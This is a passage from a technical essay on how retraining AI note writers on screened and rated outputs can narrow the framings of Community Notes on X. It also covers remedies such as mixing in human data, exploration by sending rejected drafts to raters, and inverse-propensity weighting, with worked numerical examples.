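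Each round multiplies a framing's share by its score and then rescales the shares so that they add up to 100%.

| Round | Denial | Concession | Context | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.0% |
| 5 | 19.6% | 31.6% | 48.8% | 33.9% |
| 10 | 10.2% | 26.5% | 63.3% | 34.6% |
| 20 | 2.2% | 14.6% | 83.2% | 35.4% |
| 40 | 0.1% | 3.0% | 96.9% | 35.9% |

Small differences are enough to cause this, even when the scores are perfectly accurate. After 20 rounds the average score has risen by only 2.4 percentage points, but denials have almost vanished. If the writer drafts three candidates per post, the chance that at least one is a denial has fallen from 70% to 6%. Sending raters a random sample of rejected drafts would then do little to bring denials back, because the writer hardly produces any.

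### Preference or error

The table would look the same if the scores were wrong. If people approved every framing at the same 33% rate, the writer would still converge on context notes, with no gain in approval. If the true rates were the reverse of the scores, average approval would fall from 33% to 30.6% by round 20.

Every framing still gets some ratings, so this kind of error shows up in them, unlike a self-confirming criterion. But detecting a six-point gap takes many ratings. With 500 ratings per round, each framing starts with about 167, and the difference between two framings has a standard error of about 5 points. By round 20, only about 11 of the 500 ratings are for denials. Developers should therefore compare the framings early or keep the older ratings.

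Correcting the screener stops the narrowing but doesn't reverse it. Suppose people like all three framings equally, and retraining fixes the scores after five rounds. Every framing's share is then multiplied by the same number, so the writer keeps producing 20% denials, 32% concessions and 49% context notes. To restore the original mix, the developers would have to return to an earlier version of the writer or add training data in the less common framings.

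An older simulation of recommender systems shows how to separate the two causes. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated 100 users whose true preferences they knew. They measured how much pairs of similar users consumed the same items, and compared this overlap with the overlap under an ideal recommender that ranked items by those preferences. Overlap under the ideal recommender reflects shared taste, so only the excess counts as a side effect of the loop.

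When the recommenders trained only once, they made users slightly more alike than the ideal recommender did, and the effect soon faded. When they retrained at every step on behavior they had influenced, the effect kept growing for all of them except a random recommender. Users gained nothing from the added similarity, and those who got the least value relative to the ideal tended to be the ones whose behavior had converged the most. The simulated users consumed items but wrote nothing, so the result is only an analogy for notes. Developers could still make the same comparison for a screener if they had ratings for every framing.

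### Retraining on selected outputs

The rule in the three-framings example is a special case of a general result. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) study a model that generates K candidates at a time. A person picks one, and is more likely to pick a candidate with a higher reward r. The chance of picking candidate x is e^(r(x)) divided by the sum of e^r over all K candidates. The next model trains only on the picks.

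If s(x) stands for e^r(x), then with a large K each retraining gives

new share of x = old share of x × s(x) / average s.

Smaller values of K slow the process. With two candidates at a time, the first round in the three-framings example would move the shares to 31.8%, 33.4% and 34.8%, about half as far as before.

Ferbach and colleagues also prove that each round raises the average of s by at least

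(K − 1)/K × (variance of s) / (highest s).

So improvement depends on variety, because selection stops producing gains once all the outputs have nearly the same reward.

Their main theorem is that the model converges to its own initial distribution, restricted to the outputs with the highest reward. The proof assumes that rewards have an upper limit, that the initial model gives the best outputs some probability, and that the preference never changes. It also assumes that training reproduces the selected distribution exactly, which no real model does.

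Outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions. If concessions and context notes both scored 0.36, the writer would end up using each half the time. Only an exact tie lasts, but near-ties take a long time to break. A framing that scored 0.357 would take 83 rounds, or almost seven years of monthly retraining, to fall to half the share of one that scored 0.36. Narrowing within a few years therefore depends on fairly clear differences in score.

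Ferbach and colleagues tested this with a model that generates small images in ten classes, such as airplanes and cats. In each round, the model made 50,000 images and trained on 2,500 selected ones. When selection favored airplanes, the model produced almost nothing else after ten rounds. In another test, selection favored images that a classifier was confident about, whatever their class. The classes' shares of the images still grew more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A screener could narrow the range of framings in the same way if it gave lower scores to framings that were harder for it to judge.

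Variety can also shrink without any selection. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) trained a small language model on 10,000 true logical expressions, then trained each new model on the previous one's output for 50 generations. Roughly 80% of the first model's expressions were true, and by the sixth generation all of them were. By the 39th, the model wrote the same expression every time. This may be partly because they sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which makes common outputs more common.

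### Mixing in human-written notes

Adding data from outside the loop can prevent the collapse. In the three-framings example, some of the writer's training data in every round could come from people who use the three framings equally.

| Human share of training data | Denial | Concession | Context | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 36.0% |
| 10% | 16% | 25% | 60% | 34.3% |
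| 50% | 30% | 33% | 36% | 33.2% |

These are the shares at which the writer settles. Even 10% human data keeps all three framings in use.

Ferbach and colleagues prove two general results for such mixtures. First, the average reward stays above that of the outside data. Second, the model stays within a fixed distance of those data as long as selected outputs make up less than 1/K of the training set, where K is the number of candidates compared at a time. With four candidates, the limit is a quarter. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so variety can survive with more selected data, as the table shows. In their image test, where two-thirds of the data were real, the reward rose and the classes stayed about equally common.

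In both cases the outside data stay the same. Briesch and colleagues found that fresh data slowed the loss of variety in their model but didn't stop it, though they also kept all the earlier outputs in the training set. On Community Notes, the outside data are the notes people write, and these could become less varied too if people copy the style of successful AI notes or draft their own with similar models.

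Other AI writers may not be a good substitute. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) show in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* that models trained on one another's outputs become more alike, even if each also has its own source of real data. X limits this by forbidding outside developers to train foundation models on its content, but a developer can still change a prompt to copy what succeeds.

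### Alternating between conflicting preferences

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, prove that a model can keep some variety without any outside data if the selection alternates between two preferences. Each choice follows preference A with probability q and preference B otherwise. With many candidates, the update is

new share = old share × [q × s_A / average s_A + (1 − q) × s_B / average s_B].

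The model ends up dividing its output between A's favorites and B's favorites when four conditions hold. The two sets must not overlap, and the initial model must produce some of each. Each preference must score the other's favorites well below its own, and everything outside the two sets must lose share in every round.

For example, suppose side A approves 60% of its favorite framing and 12% of side B's, and side B's approval rates are the reverse. If each side decides half the choices, the two framings settle at 50% each. If side A decides only 30%, its favorite settles at 20%, because side B's choices favor the other framing so strongly.

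The last condition is the hardest to meet. For example, there might also be a compromise framing that each side approves 40% of the time. While the two favorites are equally common, each side approves them 36% of the time on average, so the compromise gains share every round until it is the only framing left. If each side approved the compromise only 30% of the time, it would disappear instead. Alternation therefore preserves variety when people disagree strongly and have no good compromise.

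Falahati and colleagues found a similar limit in experiments. When they used two preferences with well-separated optimal points, the model kept producing outputs near both, but as they moved the points closer together, it collapsed to a compromise. On the kind of images Ferbach and colleagues used, retraining with one preference left the equivalent of one class. Two equally weighted preferences left the equivalent of three equally common classes, and five left the equivalent of 5.4. But a 30–70 split between two preferences again left about one class, so the minority preference had almost no effect. Falahati and colleagues also retrained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with two target text lengths. The lengths of its texts stayed more varied when the targets were further apart.

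This remedy is awkward for Community Notes because alternating between the two political sides would preserve notes that one side likes and the other rejects, the kind the bridging score keeps from appearing. X might do better to require a good bridging score first and then alternate between other preferences, such as brevity and detail. Nobody seems to have tried this with notes.

### The bland optimum

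A bridging score combines the views of both sides into one number, so a writer trained to maximize it learns to satisfy a single fixed preference. Li and colleagues warned that such a writer would quickly find a "safe, bland optimum". They expected AI notes to converge on a style that offends nobody, which could crowd out more expressive human writing.

They propose rewarding the writer for novel styles, framings or research as well as for high predicted scores. A simple version for the three framings would subtract 0.18 times each framing's current share from its score. The shares would then settle at 17%, 33% and 50%, where all three adjusted scores are 0.27. Average approval would be 34%, two percentage points below the maximum. But the method needs a reliable way to recognize framings. If it rewarded unusual wording instead, the writer could earn the bonus by rephrasing the same argument.

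Li and colleagues also suggest grouping nearly identical notes on a post before anyone rates them and showing raters a small, varied selection. This would require fewer ratings and give rarer framings a better chance, though only those that the writer still produces. The Community Writer makes a limited check of this kind. When it revises a note it has already submitted, a language model judges whether the changes add anything, and the system adjusts that judgment by how closely the two texts match. In June 2026 it drafted revisions for 35,993 posts and submitted one for only 3.8% of them, although other rejectors also blocked some. Detecting a stock framing would require comparing notes on different posts. The Recent Context Rejector that Miller and colleagues describe does this, but it is meant to block only drafts that repeat a pattern from recent failures, so a framing that raters keep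 approving would pass however often the writer used it.

### Are AI-written notes becoming more alike?

No one seems to have published measurements of how much the framings of AI-written notes vary, or of whether their range has narrowed. Li and Bakker list the effect on diversity among the things researchers still need to evaluate.

Li and Bakker's own comparison covers averages. Their AI writer's notes were longer than human notes on the same posts (36 words against 27) and harder to read, and raters less often called them argumentative or biased. The AI notes were also more negative in tone, so they weren't bland in every sense. By one measure, their sources were less concentrated. The most cited site, Reuters, appeared in 7.7% of AI notes, while 18.7% of human notes linked to X. But links to X can lead to posts by millions of people. The AI writer also wasn't trained on note ratings,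 so the comparison couldn't show the effect of the loop.

Studies of other kinds of writing suggest that a language model working alone starts from a narrow range. In *Who Thinks First?* (2026), essays written entirely by AI were 63.6% less spread out in meaning than essays people wrote alone. Essays people wrote with AI help were slightly more varied than those written without it. But *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) found that access to an AI writing tool made petitions 23% more similar to one another on average.

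The range of framings also depends on the number of writers. On Community Notes, a few AI accounts write about half of the visible notes, and Indicator observed that their languages and topics reflect how their operators set them up. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) found that different communities on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, sounded much alike, mostly because the same agents posted in several of them. A fair test of the loop would therefore compare one AI writer with its own earlier versions rather than with thousands of human authors, who would differ more than one writer does even without the loop.

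### Collaborative Notes as a source of outside ideas

People can also introduce framings that the model wouldn't have tried. In Collaborative Notes, a language model drafts a note, and contributors rate it and can suggest changes in their own words. The system then decides whether to write a new version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* analyzes all 19,146 versions up to May 5, 2026, on 10,600 posts. Of the 211,850 pieces of feedback, about 10,500 were written suggestions and the rest were ratings.

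About 40% of the suggestions challenged a claim, 21% discussed whether the post needed a note under the programme's rules, and 16% asked for more context. The system adopted 37.7% of the suggestions that criticized sources and 31.3% of those about editing, but only 1.2% of those that expressed a value judgment. The paper's abstract instead ranks factual corrections and added context as the most likely to be adopted.

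The suggestions that the system adopted most often weren't clearly the most useful. The researchers compared bridging scores before and after 285 revisions that used at least one suggestion.

| Type of suggestion adopted | Associated change in bridging score |
|---|---|
| Whether the post needs a note | +0.086 |
| Challenge to a claim | +0.085 |
| Editing | +0.081 |
| More context, or criticism of sources | Positive, but could be chance |

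These gains are substantial, given that a note needs a score of 0.40 to appear. But the comparison includes only suggestions that the system adopted, which may have been better than the rest. Improvements tended to be larger with contributors who had rated many notes and smaller with those who held extreme political positions.

A challenge to the draft's main claim could well change its framing, for instance from "this is false" to "this is true but out of date", but the study didn't measure this. Some features of the system also work against variety. It rejects stylistically unusual drafts before publication, and a language model selects which suggestions to use. Most of the people giving feedback were experienced contributors, 83% of whom had already earned the right to write notes, and they were more politically polarized than other raters.

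Only 1.8% of collaborative notes became Helpful, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes. One likely reason is that half of the collaborative notes had five or fewer raters. Yet 76.5% of the posts they addressed had no other proposed note. If X trains its writing models on Helpful notes, though, few ideas from collaborative notes will get into the training data.

### Measuring the variety of framings

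The most direct way to measure this narrowing is to label each note's framing and calculate the effective number of framings, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. Three equally common framings give 3. In the first table, the number falls to 2.1 after ten rounds and 1.4 after 20. Language models can probably do the labeling, since GPT-5.5's labels for the purpose of suggestions agreed well with people's labels in the Collaborative Notes study. The measure is limited by its list of labels, because a new framing has to fit an old category, and a broad category such as "adds context" can hide a lot of repetition.

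Embeddings don't require a list. An embedding is a string of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so researchers can calculate the average similarity across all pairs of notes, as the petition study did. But embeddings depend heavily on subject matter, so a week dominated by one news story would look like a loss of variety. An average can also miss clusters, because notes that repeat just two very different arguments can score the same as notes that are all moderately different.

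Wording is even easier to compare. Briesch and colleagues counted the changes needed to turn one text into another, which catches copying but misses paraphrase. Measures of wording and meaning can also give different results. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites evidence that training models to follow instructions made their vocabulary more varied but their meaning less so. Another measure is how much new content each additional text adds. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites work in which collections of AI texts added new content more slowly than human ones, even with varied prompts. This measure depends on the order of the texts and can count errors as new content.

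To remove the influence of the news, X could give each new version of the writer the same few hundred old posts and compare the framings of its drafts, which wouldn't require any ratings. X could also measure variety separately among drafts, submitted notes and Helpful notes. If drafts are varied but submissions aren't, the screening is narrowing the range. If submissions are varied but Helpful notes aren't, the cause is more likely to be the raters' preferences or a shortage of ratings.

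### When convergence is good

If one framing serves readers best, the writer should use it more. Chaney and colleagues likewise say that homogenization isn't inherently bad, because some of it comes from learning what people like. Readers usually see only one note on a post, so they lose little if notes on other posts use the same framing. In the three-framings example, full convergence raises approval from 33% to 36%, which would mean more helpful notes for the same number of ratings.

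This argument is strongest when the framing is best for every kind of post, and weaker when it is only best on average. Suppose 80% of posts are false and 20% are true but misleading. People approve 42% of denials on false posts but only 12% on misleading ones, or 36% overall. They approve 27% of context notes on false posts and 42% on misleading ones, or 30% overall. A writer that always used denials would get 36% approval, while one that matched the framing to the post would get 42%. A language model can learn to match them if its training data include enough successful notes on both kinds of post. It is less likely to learn this if the screener judges framings by their overall approval rates.

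Preferences can also change. If the three scores reversed after 20 rounds, so that denials scored 36% and context notes 30%, the writer would need about another 20 rounds to return to roughly equal shares. With monthly retraining, it would mostly write the least-liked framing for well over a year. The novelty reward described above would lower approval by two points but keep the share of denials at 17%, so the writer could adapt much sooner. The reward seems worthwhile where tastes shift with the news, but not where one framing has stayed ahead for years on every kind of post.

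## Exploration: sending some rejected items to human raters

A reward for novelty can keep a writer producing unusual notes, but developers learn little from them if the screener blocks them all. Exploration means sending human raters some of the notes that the screener would reject, to learn from their ratings. Many of these notes will do badly, so the difficulty is finding the ones the screener underrates without wasting too many ratings.

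### Rules for choosing trials

In the two-kinds example, the screener passes any kind of note with predicted approval above 25%. It predicts 20% for context notes, but people would approve 40% of them.

The simplest rule is to send each rejected draft to human raters with the same fixed probability, such as 5%, however low its score. Because the developers know this probability exactly, they can use the resulting ratings to estimate how people would have rated the other rejected drafts.

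An upper confidence bound rule looks for uncertainty instead. It adds a bonus to each prediction, so that it judges a kind of note by the highest approval rate that still fits the evidence. For an approval rate p measured on n ratings, a common choice is

p + 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

If the 20% comes from only ten ratings, the total is 45% and context notes pass, but if it comes from 500, the total is 23.5% and they fail. If the measured rate stayed at 20%, context notes would keep passing until they had about 250 ratings.

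Thompson sampling explores by picking an approval rate at random for each kind of note, favoring rates that are likelier given the data, and acting as if that rate were true. With two approvals in ten ratings and no earlier evidence, the random rate is above 25% about 46% of the time. With 100 approvals in 500 ratings, this happens only 0.5% of the time, so the method explores less as ratings accumulate.

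A language model has no count of ratings for each kind of note, so developers have to estimate its uncertainty another way. They could, for instance, train several versions of the screener and measure how much their predictions differ. If every version is confidently wrong about context notes, the bonus will be small and few of those notes will be tried. Raising the bonus doesn't fully solve this. Wang and colleagues point out that a very large bonus favors the drafts the model is most uncertain about, and that only a separate random component samples all drafts evenly.

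Developers can also set a quota for each framing, such as at least ten ratings per round. This helps most with rare framings. If the writer has almost stopped using a framing, developers will have to ask it for examples.

Lin and colleagues used a similar rule to stop their model from dropping good ideas after one bad test. Their revised system develops each type of change separately and tries every type before concentrating on the best. Its average score on new questions was 6.2% higher than the original system's. But the revision also hid the test questions from the model, so exploration may explain only part of the gain.

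### Why softening the choice above the threshold doesn't help

Some systems add randomness by occasionally choosing a lower-scoring draft. In Wang and colleagues' version, the probability of choosing a draft with predicted value u is proportional to e^(βu) if u reaches the threshold, and zero otherwise. A lower β makes these probabilities more even among the drafts that reach the threshold.

Suppose three drafts have predicted approval of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the threshold is 25%. Their chances of being chosen are 88%, 12% and zero with β = 10, and 50%, 50% and zero with β = 0. The third draft is never chosen because the threshold removes it before the random choice. The Community Writer's random second drafts are limited in the same way, since they must also pass every rejector.

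Random error in the scores lets through some notes that would otherwise be rejected, but mostly those just below the threshold. If each of 100 simulated jurors has a 20% chance of approving a note, more than 25 of them will approve it about 9% of the time. If each has a 10% chance, this almost never happens. The notes that the screener underrates most therefore remain untested.

Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, prove that more data of the same kind may not help. They consider a lender that gains 1 from each loan a borrower repays and pays a cost c for every loan. Its average gain is the average over all applicants of

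π(x) × (P(x) − c),

where π(x) is the chance that the lender accepts an applicant with features x, and P(x) is the chance that this applicant would repay.

If the lender starts with a threshold rule that rejects a group worth accepting, that group is missing from its data. A new rule that accepts the group then has the same measured gain as one that rejects it. Even with unlimited data from the old rule, the lender could not tell which new rule is better.

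Kilbertus and colleagues propose learning a random decision rule directly, rather than training a predictor and applying a threshold. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) describes such exploring rules as giving everyone a nonzero chance of acceptance. For a screener with a threshold of 25%, the chance of passing might fall smoothly with the score: 50% for a score of 25%, 27% for a score of 20%, and 5% for a score of 10%. In Kilbertus and colleagues' experiments on synthetic and real data, learning decisions this way worked better than learning predictions from accepted cases.

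### How quickly trials correct an error

If people rate 5% of the 500 rejected context notes, the developers get 25 trial ratings per round. Suppose the approval rate in these ratings replaces the old estimate of 20%. Six approvals out of 25 make 24%, just below the threshold, so context notes need at least seven to pass. With a true approval rate of 40%, this happens about 93% of the time. The chance that context notes are still rejected after two rounds is about 0.5%.

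A rare framing takes much longer. If only 20 notes per batch open with a concession, sending 5% of them to raters gives one trial rating per round on average, and none in about a third of rounds. Replacing the old estimate with a single rating would set the prediction to either zero or 100%, so the developers would have to combine ratings from several rounds. Collecting 25 would take about 25 rounds, or two years of monthly retraining. With a quota of ten ratings per round, the framing would have an 83% chance of passing after the first round.

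Correction is also slow if the model gives old data a lot of weight. Suppose the old estimate counts as much as N ratings with 20% approval, and m new ratings have 40% approval. The combined estimate is above 25% when

0.2N + 0.4m > 0.25(N + m),

which simplifies to m > N/3. The new ratings therefore need at least a third of the old estimate's weight.

| Context notes per batch | Treatment of the old estimate | Trial ratings per round | Typical time until they pass |
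|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Replaced | 25 | 1 round |
| 20 | Replaced once there are 25 new ratings | 1 | 25 rounds |
| 500 | Counts as 500 ratings | 25 | 7 rounds |
| 500 | Counts as 5,000 ratings | 25 | 67 rounds |

Retraining on all past data can therefore cancel much of the benefit of exploration, even though older ratings help prevent other errors. Developers could keep the old ratings but give the trial ratings more weight.

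Reacting quickly can also cause false alarms. If people approved only 20% of context notes, at least seven of the 25 trial ratings would still be approvals about 22% of the time. The screener would then pass all 500 context notes in the next round and go back to rejecting them once the low ratings came in. If each round's trials replaced the old estimate, this would happen every five or six rounds on average. Requiring at least seven approvals in two consecutive rounds would cut the chance of a false alarm to about 5%, and context notes with 40% approval would still pass about 86% of the time.

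### A test on job applicants

Hiring provides a detailed test of exploration under selective labels, because a company learns how good applicants are only if it interviews them. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) studied 88,666 applications for business and data jobs at a large US company between 2016 and April 2019. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and about one interview in ten led to a hire.

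The researchers trained algorithms on the 2,617 interviews from 2016 and 2017 to predict whether the company would hire an applicant after an interview. The algorithms then chose from the 39,947 people who applied in 2018 and early 2019, selecting as many as the recruiters had.

They compared three approaches. A static algorithm kept its original training data. An updated one added the outcomes of applicants it selected and retrained. An exploring one also retrained, but used an upper confidence bound. Its bonus for an applicant with features x was

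1.96 × √((x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)),

where x̄ is the average applicant and V measures how much the features vary across the training data. With a single feature, the square root is the applicant's distance from the average, divided by the square root of the sum of squared distances in the training data. The bonus is therefore largest for people who differ from the average in ways the algorithm has rarely seen. Four times as much similar data would halve it.

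An earlier version of the paper, from 2020, compares all three algorithms with the recruiters.

| Who chose | Black or Hispanic | Women | Share the company would hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 35% | 10% |
| Static algorithm | 2% | 41% | 15% |
| Updated algorithm | 5% | 50% | 30% |
| Exploring algorithm | 23% | 39% | 25% |

The recruiters' hire rate is the actual rate, and the others are estimates. Retraining without exploration doubled the static algorithm's estimated hire rate, so such retraining can be very useful even though it leaves some errors about rejected applicants uncorrected. In the 2024 version, the estimated hire rates were 32% for the updated algorithm and 27% for the exploring one. Black and Hispanic applicants again made up a far larger share of the exploring algorithm's selections, at 24.3% compared with 4.2% for the updated algorithm.

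Exploration didn't improve the hire rate over these 16 months. The estimates suggest that the updated algorithm started ahead and the exploring one had caught up by the end, but the difference was too noisy to be sure. The exploring algorithm's clearer benefit was choosing a much wider range of people, who were still more than twice as likely to be hired as the recruiters' choices.

The results also depended on which features counted as unusual. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from the data, the exploring algorithm's share of Black and Hispanic applicants fell from 24% to 14%. The share of Asian applicants rose from 43% to 63%, because their varied education and work histories made them look more unusual. A screener whose bonus mostly rewarded unusual topics could have a similar problem, because it would learn little about unusual framings.

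A quota did much worse. When the researchers made the updated algorithm select Black and Hispanic applicants in proportion to their 13% share of applications, its estimated hire rate fell to about 10%. They think timing was the main reason, because the quota required about one such applicant from every group of 100, whether or not the group included a strong one. A quota for framings might therefore work better over a month than over a day. It could also apply only to a small number of trials rather than to everything the screener passes.

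### Limits of testing on past interviews

The company's recruiters decided who got a real interview, so the algorithms could learn only from applicants the recruiters had also selected. Li, Raymond and Bergman give the example of an algorithm that would select 50 theater majors when recruiters interviewed only five. It gets five outcomes instead of 50, so its estimates stay more uncertain and it keeps giving theater majors a large bonus. If the recruiters had picked the five best, the algorithm would also overestimate the other 45.

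The estimated hire rates have a similar weakness. For applicants the recruiters rejected, the researchers relied on the outcomes of similar applicants who were interviewed. This works only if recruiters weren't using important information that is missing from the data. The researchers could check this because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random. If strict recruiters could spot quality that wasn't recorded in the data, the applicants they chose should have done better in interviews than those chosen by lenient recruiters, but they didn't.

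Also, the study measured quality by the company's own hiring decisions, which could reflect its interviewers' biases. Only 180 of the people hired had performance ratings, too few to show whether the algorithms found better employees.

The researchers avoided some of these problems by simulating changes in applicant quality, which let them assign an outcome to everyone. In one simulation, the chance that the company would hire a Black applicant rose steadily during 2018 until it reached 100%. The exploring algorithm detected the improvement much sooner than the updated one, which selected few Black applicants and so got little data on them. When the researchers simulated a fall in quality, the exploring algorithm sharply reduced its selections from that group once it detected the change.

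X couldn't run even this imperfect test on drafts its rejectors block, because a fixed screener, unlike a group of recruiters, doesn't let comparable drafts through. X would have to collect new ratings instead.

### What trials cost

Developers also use exploration to train language models. Wang and colleagues mention BOTS, a method that uses Thompson sampling to choose which problems a model practices on. Software checks the answers, so an unhelpful trial wastes only computing time, whereas sending a rejected item to human raters uses their time, which is much scarcer.

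In the two-kinds example, if people approved 20% of context notes, 25 trial ratings of them would produce five approvals, compared with 7.5 if the same ratings went to corrections. If the true rate for context notes is 40%, discovering this can raise approvals from 150 to 200 for every 500 ratings. Leaving aside false alarms, 20 rounds of fruitless trials lose about as many approvals as one round of that improvement gains.

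Real trials need more ratings because a note effectively needs ten ratings to become Helpful, so 25 trial notes would take about 250 ratings. The Community Writer submitted nothing in roughly 200,000 cases from June 2026. Sending raters one draft from 5% of those cases would add 10,000 notes and increase its submissions by a quarter. If trials made up only a tenth of all submissions, there would be about 4,400 of them, or one for every 45 of those cases.

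Trials would also lower the hit rate that determines an AI writer's daily quota on X. If a tenth of submissions are trials with a hit rate of 5% and the rest have a hit rate of 20%, the total is

0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.5%.

This is below the 20% needed for the maximum quota of 500 notes a day. To stay at 20%, the writer would have to raise the hit rate of its other notes to 21.7%.

Some trials could harm raters. A screener may reject a draft for being abusive or unsupported by its source, and people shouldn't have to read abuse to help train a model. Developers could limit trials to drafts rejected for low predicted approval and ask staff to check a sample of the others. Ordinary readers face less risk because they see only the notes that reach Helpful status.

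X would have to exempt trial notes from early deletion, because early deletion would end many trials before they produced much information. It would also have to leave failed trials off the Recent Context Rejector's list of examples, so that they don't lead it to block more similar drafts.

### Who should pay for exploration

X is in the best position to bear the burden of testing rejected notes, because it sets the quotas and benefits when any writer improves. Ratings on Community Notes are public, so other developers can learn from one writer's trials without risking their own hit rates. If each writer has to bear the burden of its own trials, there will probably be too few of them.

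X could leave a small number of trial notes out of the hit rate. It would need to choose the trials itself, because writers might otherwise label every doubtful note a trial. For example, a writer could upload the drafts its screener rejected, and X could pick a few at random as trials. The writer would then get ratings on those drafts without losing quota.

The volunteers would still do the extra work. X could spread the trials evenly and limit how many each person sees, so that the same people don't keep getting poor notes. It could also invite volunteers to opt in, or pay people to rate trials. But people who choose to rate rejected drafts may have different tastes from ordinary raters. Assigning trials at random among all active raters would make the results easier to trust.

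### When exploration isn't worth it

Li, Raymond and Bergman expect exploration to add little when a company has plenty of data and the quality of applicants isn't changing. A screener with thousands of recent ratings for every framing is in a similar position. Exploration is more useful for new subjects, rare framings and periods when people's tastes are changing.

How much to explore also depends on how long the developers will use what they learn. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) finds that the best policy for long-run average reward always keeps some chance of accepting, whereas the best policy for someone who cares less about later rewards can stop accepting entirely. If X plans to replace a screener next month, a year of trials to improve it makes little sense unless the ratings can also train its replacement.

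Trials of context notes are also less useful if volunteers already write plenty of them. X should then focus its trials on what only the Community Writer produces, or on how its context notes differ from human ones.

Random trials may be unacceptable where mistakes do serious harm. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that deploying a policy in order to learn from it may not be feasible when the consequences for people are serious, and suggests developing methods that learn from historical data. A poor note that only raters see does much less harm than wrongly granted bail or a bad loan, so the case for sending raters a small random share of rejected drafts is stronger on Community Notes. However, X should not show raters any drafts that contain abuse or private information.

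## Inverse-propensity weighting, bounds and audit samples

Exploration produces a lopsided set of ratings. If the screener passes all 500 corrections and sends raters a random 5% of the 500 context notes, corrections make up half of the batch but 95% of the rated notes. Developers can adjust for this imbalance because they set the 5% rate themselves.

### The weighted estimate

A note's propensity is the probability that it goes to human raters. In this example it is 1 for corrections and 0.05 for context notes. Inverse-propensity weighting weights each rated note by one divided by its propensity, so each rated context note counts as 20 context notes.

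Suppose people approve 150 of the 500 corrections and 10 of the 25 context notes. The raw approval rate is 160 out of 525, or 30.5%. The weighted rate is

(150 × 1 + 10 × 20) / 1,000 = 35%,

which is the true rate for the whole batch.

In general, let y_i be 1 if people would approve note i and 0 if they wouldn't. Let O_i be 1 if they rate it and 0 if they don't, and let p_i be its propensity. For a batch of N notes, the estimate is

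(1/N) × the sum of O_i y_i / p_i.

Note i adds y_i/p_i to the sum with probability p_i, and otherwise adds nothing. Its average contribution is p_i × y_i/p_i = y_i, so the estimate is right on average over all the random draws the developers could have made. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) gives this proof, which requires every propensity to be correct and above zero but doesn't require the draws to be independent. The same weights can be used to estimate other averages, such as the screener's prediction error.

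Weighting costs precision, because 25 context notes now determine half of the result. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

1,000² / (500 × 1² + 25 × 20²) = 95.

The 525 ratings are therefore about as informative as 95 ratings of notes drawn evenly from the batch. The standard error is about 5 percentage points, compared with 2 for 525 evenly drawn notes. *JAWS* (2022) found the same pattern with weighted prediction intervals, whose reliability varied almost exactly as much as that of unweighted intervals built from a correspondingly smaller sample.

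### Taming large weights

A random 5% of 500 notes averages 25 but could easily be 20 or 30, and each extra context note adds 20 to the total weight. The table assumes that people approve 40% of the trial notes in every case, so only the number they rate varies.

| Method | 20 trial notes | 25 trial notes | 30 trial notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw average | 30.4% | 30.5% | 30.6% |
| Weighted | 31.0% | 35.0% | 39.0% |
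| Self-normalized | 34.4% | 35.0% | 35.5% |
| Self-normalized, weights capped at 10 | 32.9% | 33.3% | 33.8% |
| Doubly robust, predicting 20% for context notes | 33.0% | 35.0% | 37.0% |

The self-normalized version divides by the sum of the weights instead of by the 1,000 notes in the batch. With 30 trial notes, the weights add up to 1,100, so dividing by their sum cancels most of the surplus. Schnabel and colleagues note that this usually reduces the random error but adds a small bias.

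Clipping caps the weights. A cap of 10 weights context notes as if their propensity were 10%, which underweights them and lowers the estimate to 33.3%. But the effective sample size rises from 95 to about 188, and the typical error, including both bias and random error, falls from 5 points to 4. With ten times as many notes of each kind, the typical error would be 2.0 points with the cap and 1.6 without it, because more data reduces random error but not bias. Schnabel and colleagues derive the same trade-off for learning and conclude that overestimating small propensities can help if it reduces variability more than it adds bias.

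A doubly robust estimate starts from a prediction m_i for every note and uses the ratings to correct it:

m_i + (O_i / p_i) × (y_i − m_i).

Suppose the screener predicts 30% for corrections and 20% for context notes, an average of 25%. Its predictions for corrections are right on average. For context notes, it predicted 5 approvals out of 25, but there were 10. The 5 extra approvals add 5 × 20 / 1,000, or 10 points, which raises the estimate to 35%. The method is called doubly robust because its estimate is right on average if either the propensities or the predictions are correct. Developers who set the propensities themselves know them exactly, so bad predictions only make the estimate noisier. If the screener had predicted 40% for context notes, all three columns in the table would show 35%.

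### Where weighting stops helping

Weighting cannot make up for a kind of note that people never rate. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods*, distinguish random from structural violations of positivity (also called common support). A violation is random if a round of trials happens to include no notes of a rare framing, and more rounds will fix it. A hard threshold causes a structural violation. Liu and colleagues point out that the bias of some methods for trimming or capping weights vanishes as data accumulate, but only when the violation is random.

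They also review methods that narrow the question to the effect on people who could plausibly have received either treatment. A developer could likewise report the approval rate only for notes with a reasonable chance of being rated. That rate is legitimate, but it leaves out the notes on which the screener's errors are hardest to find.

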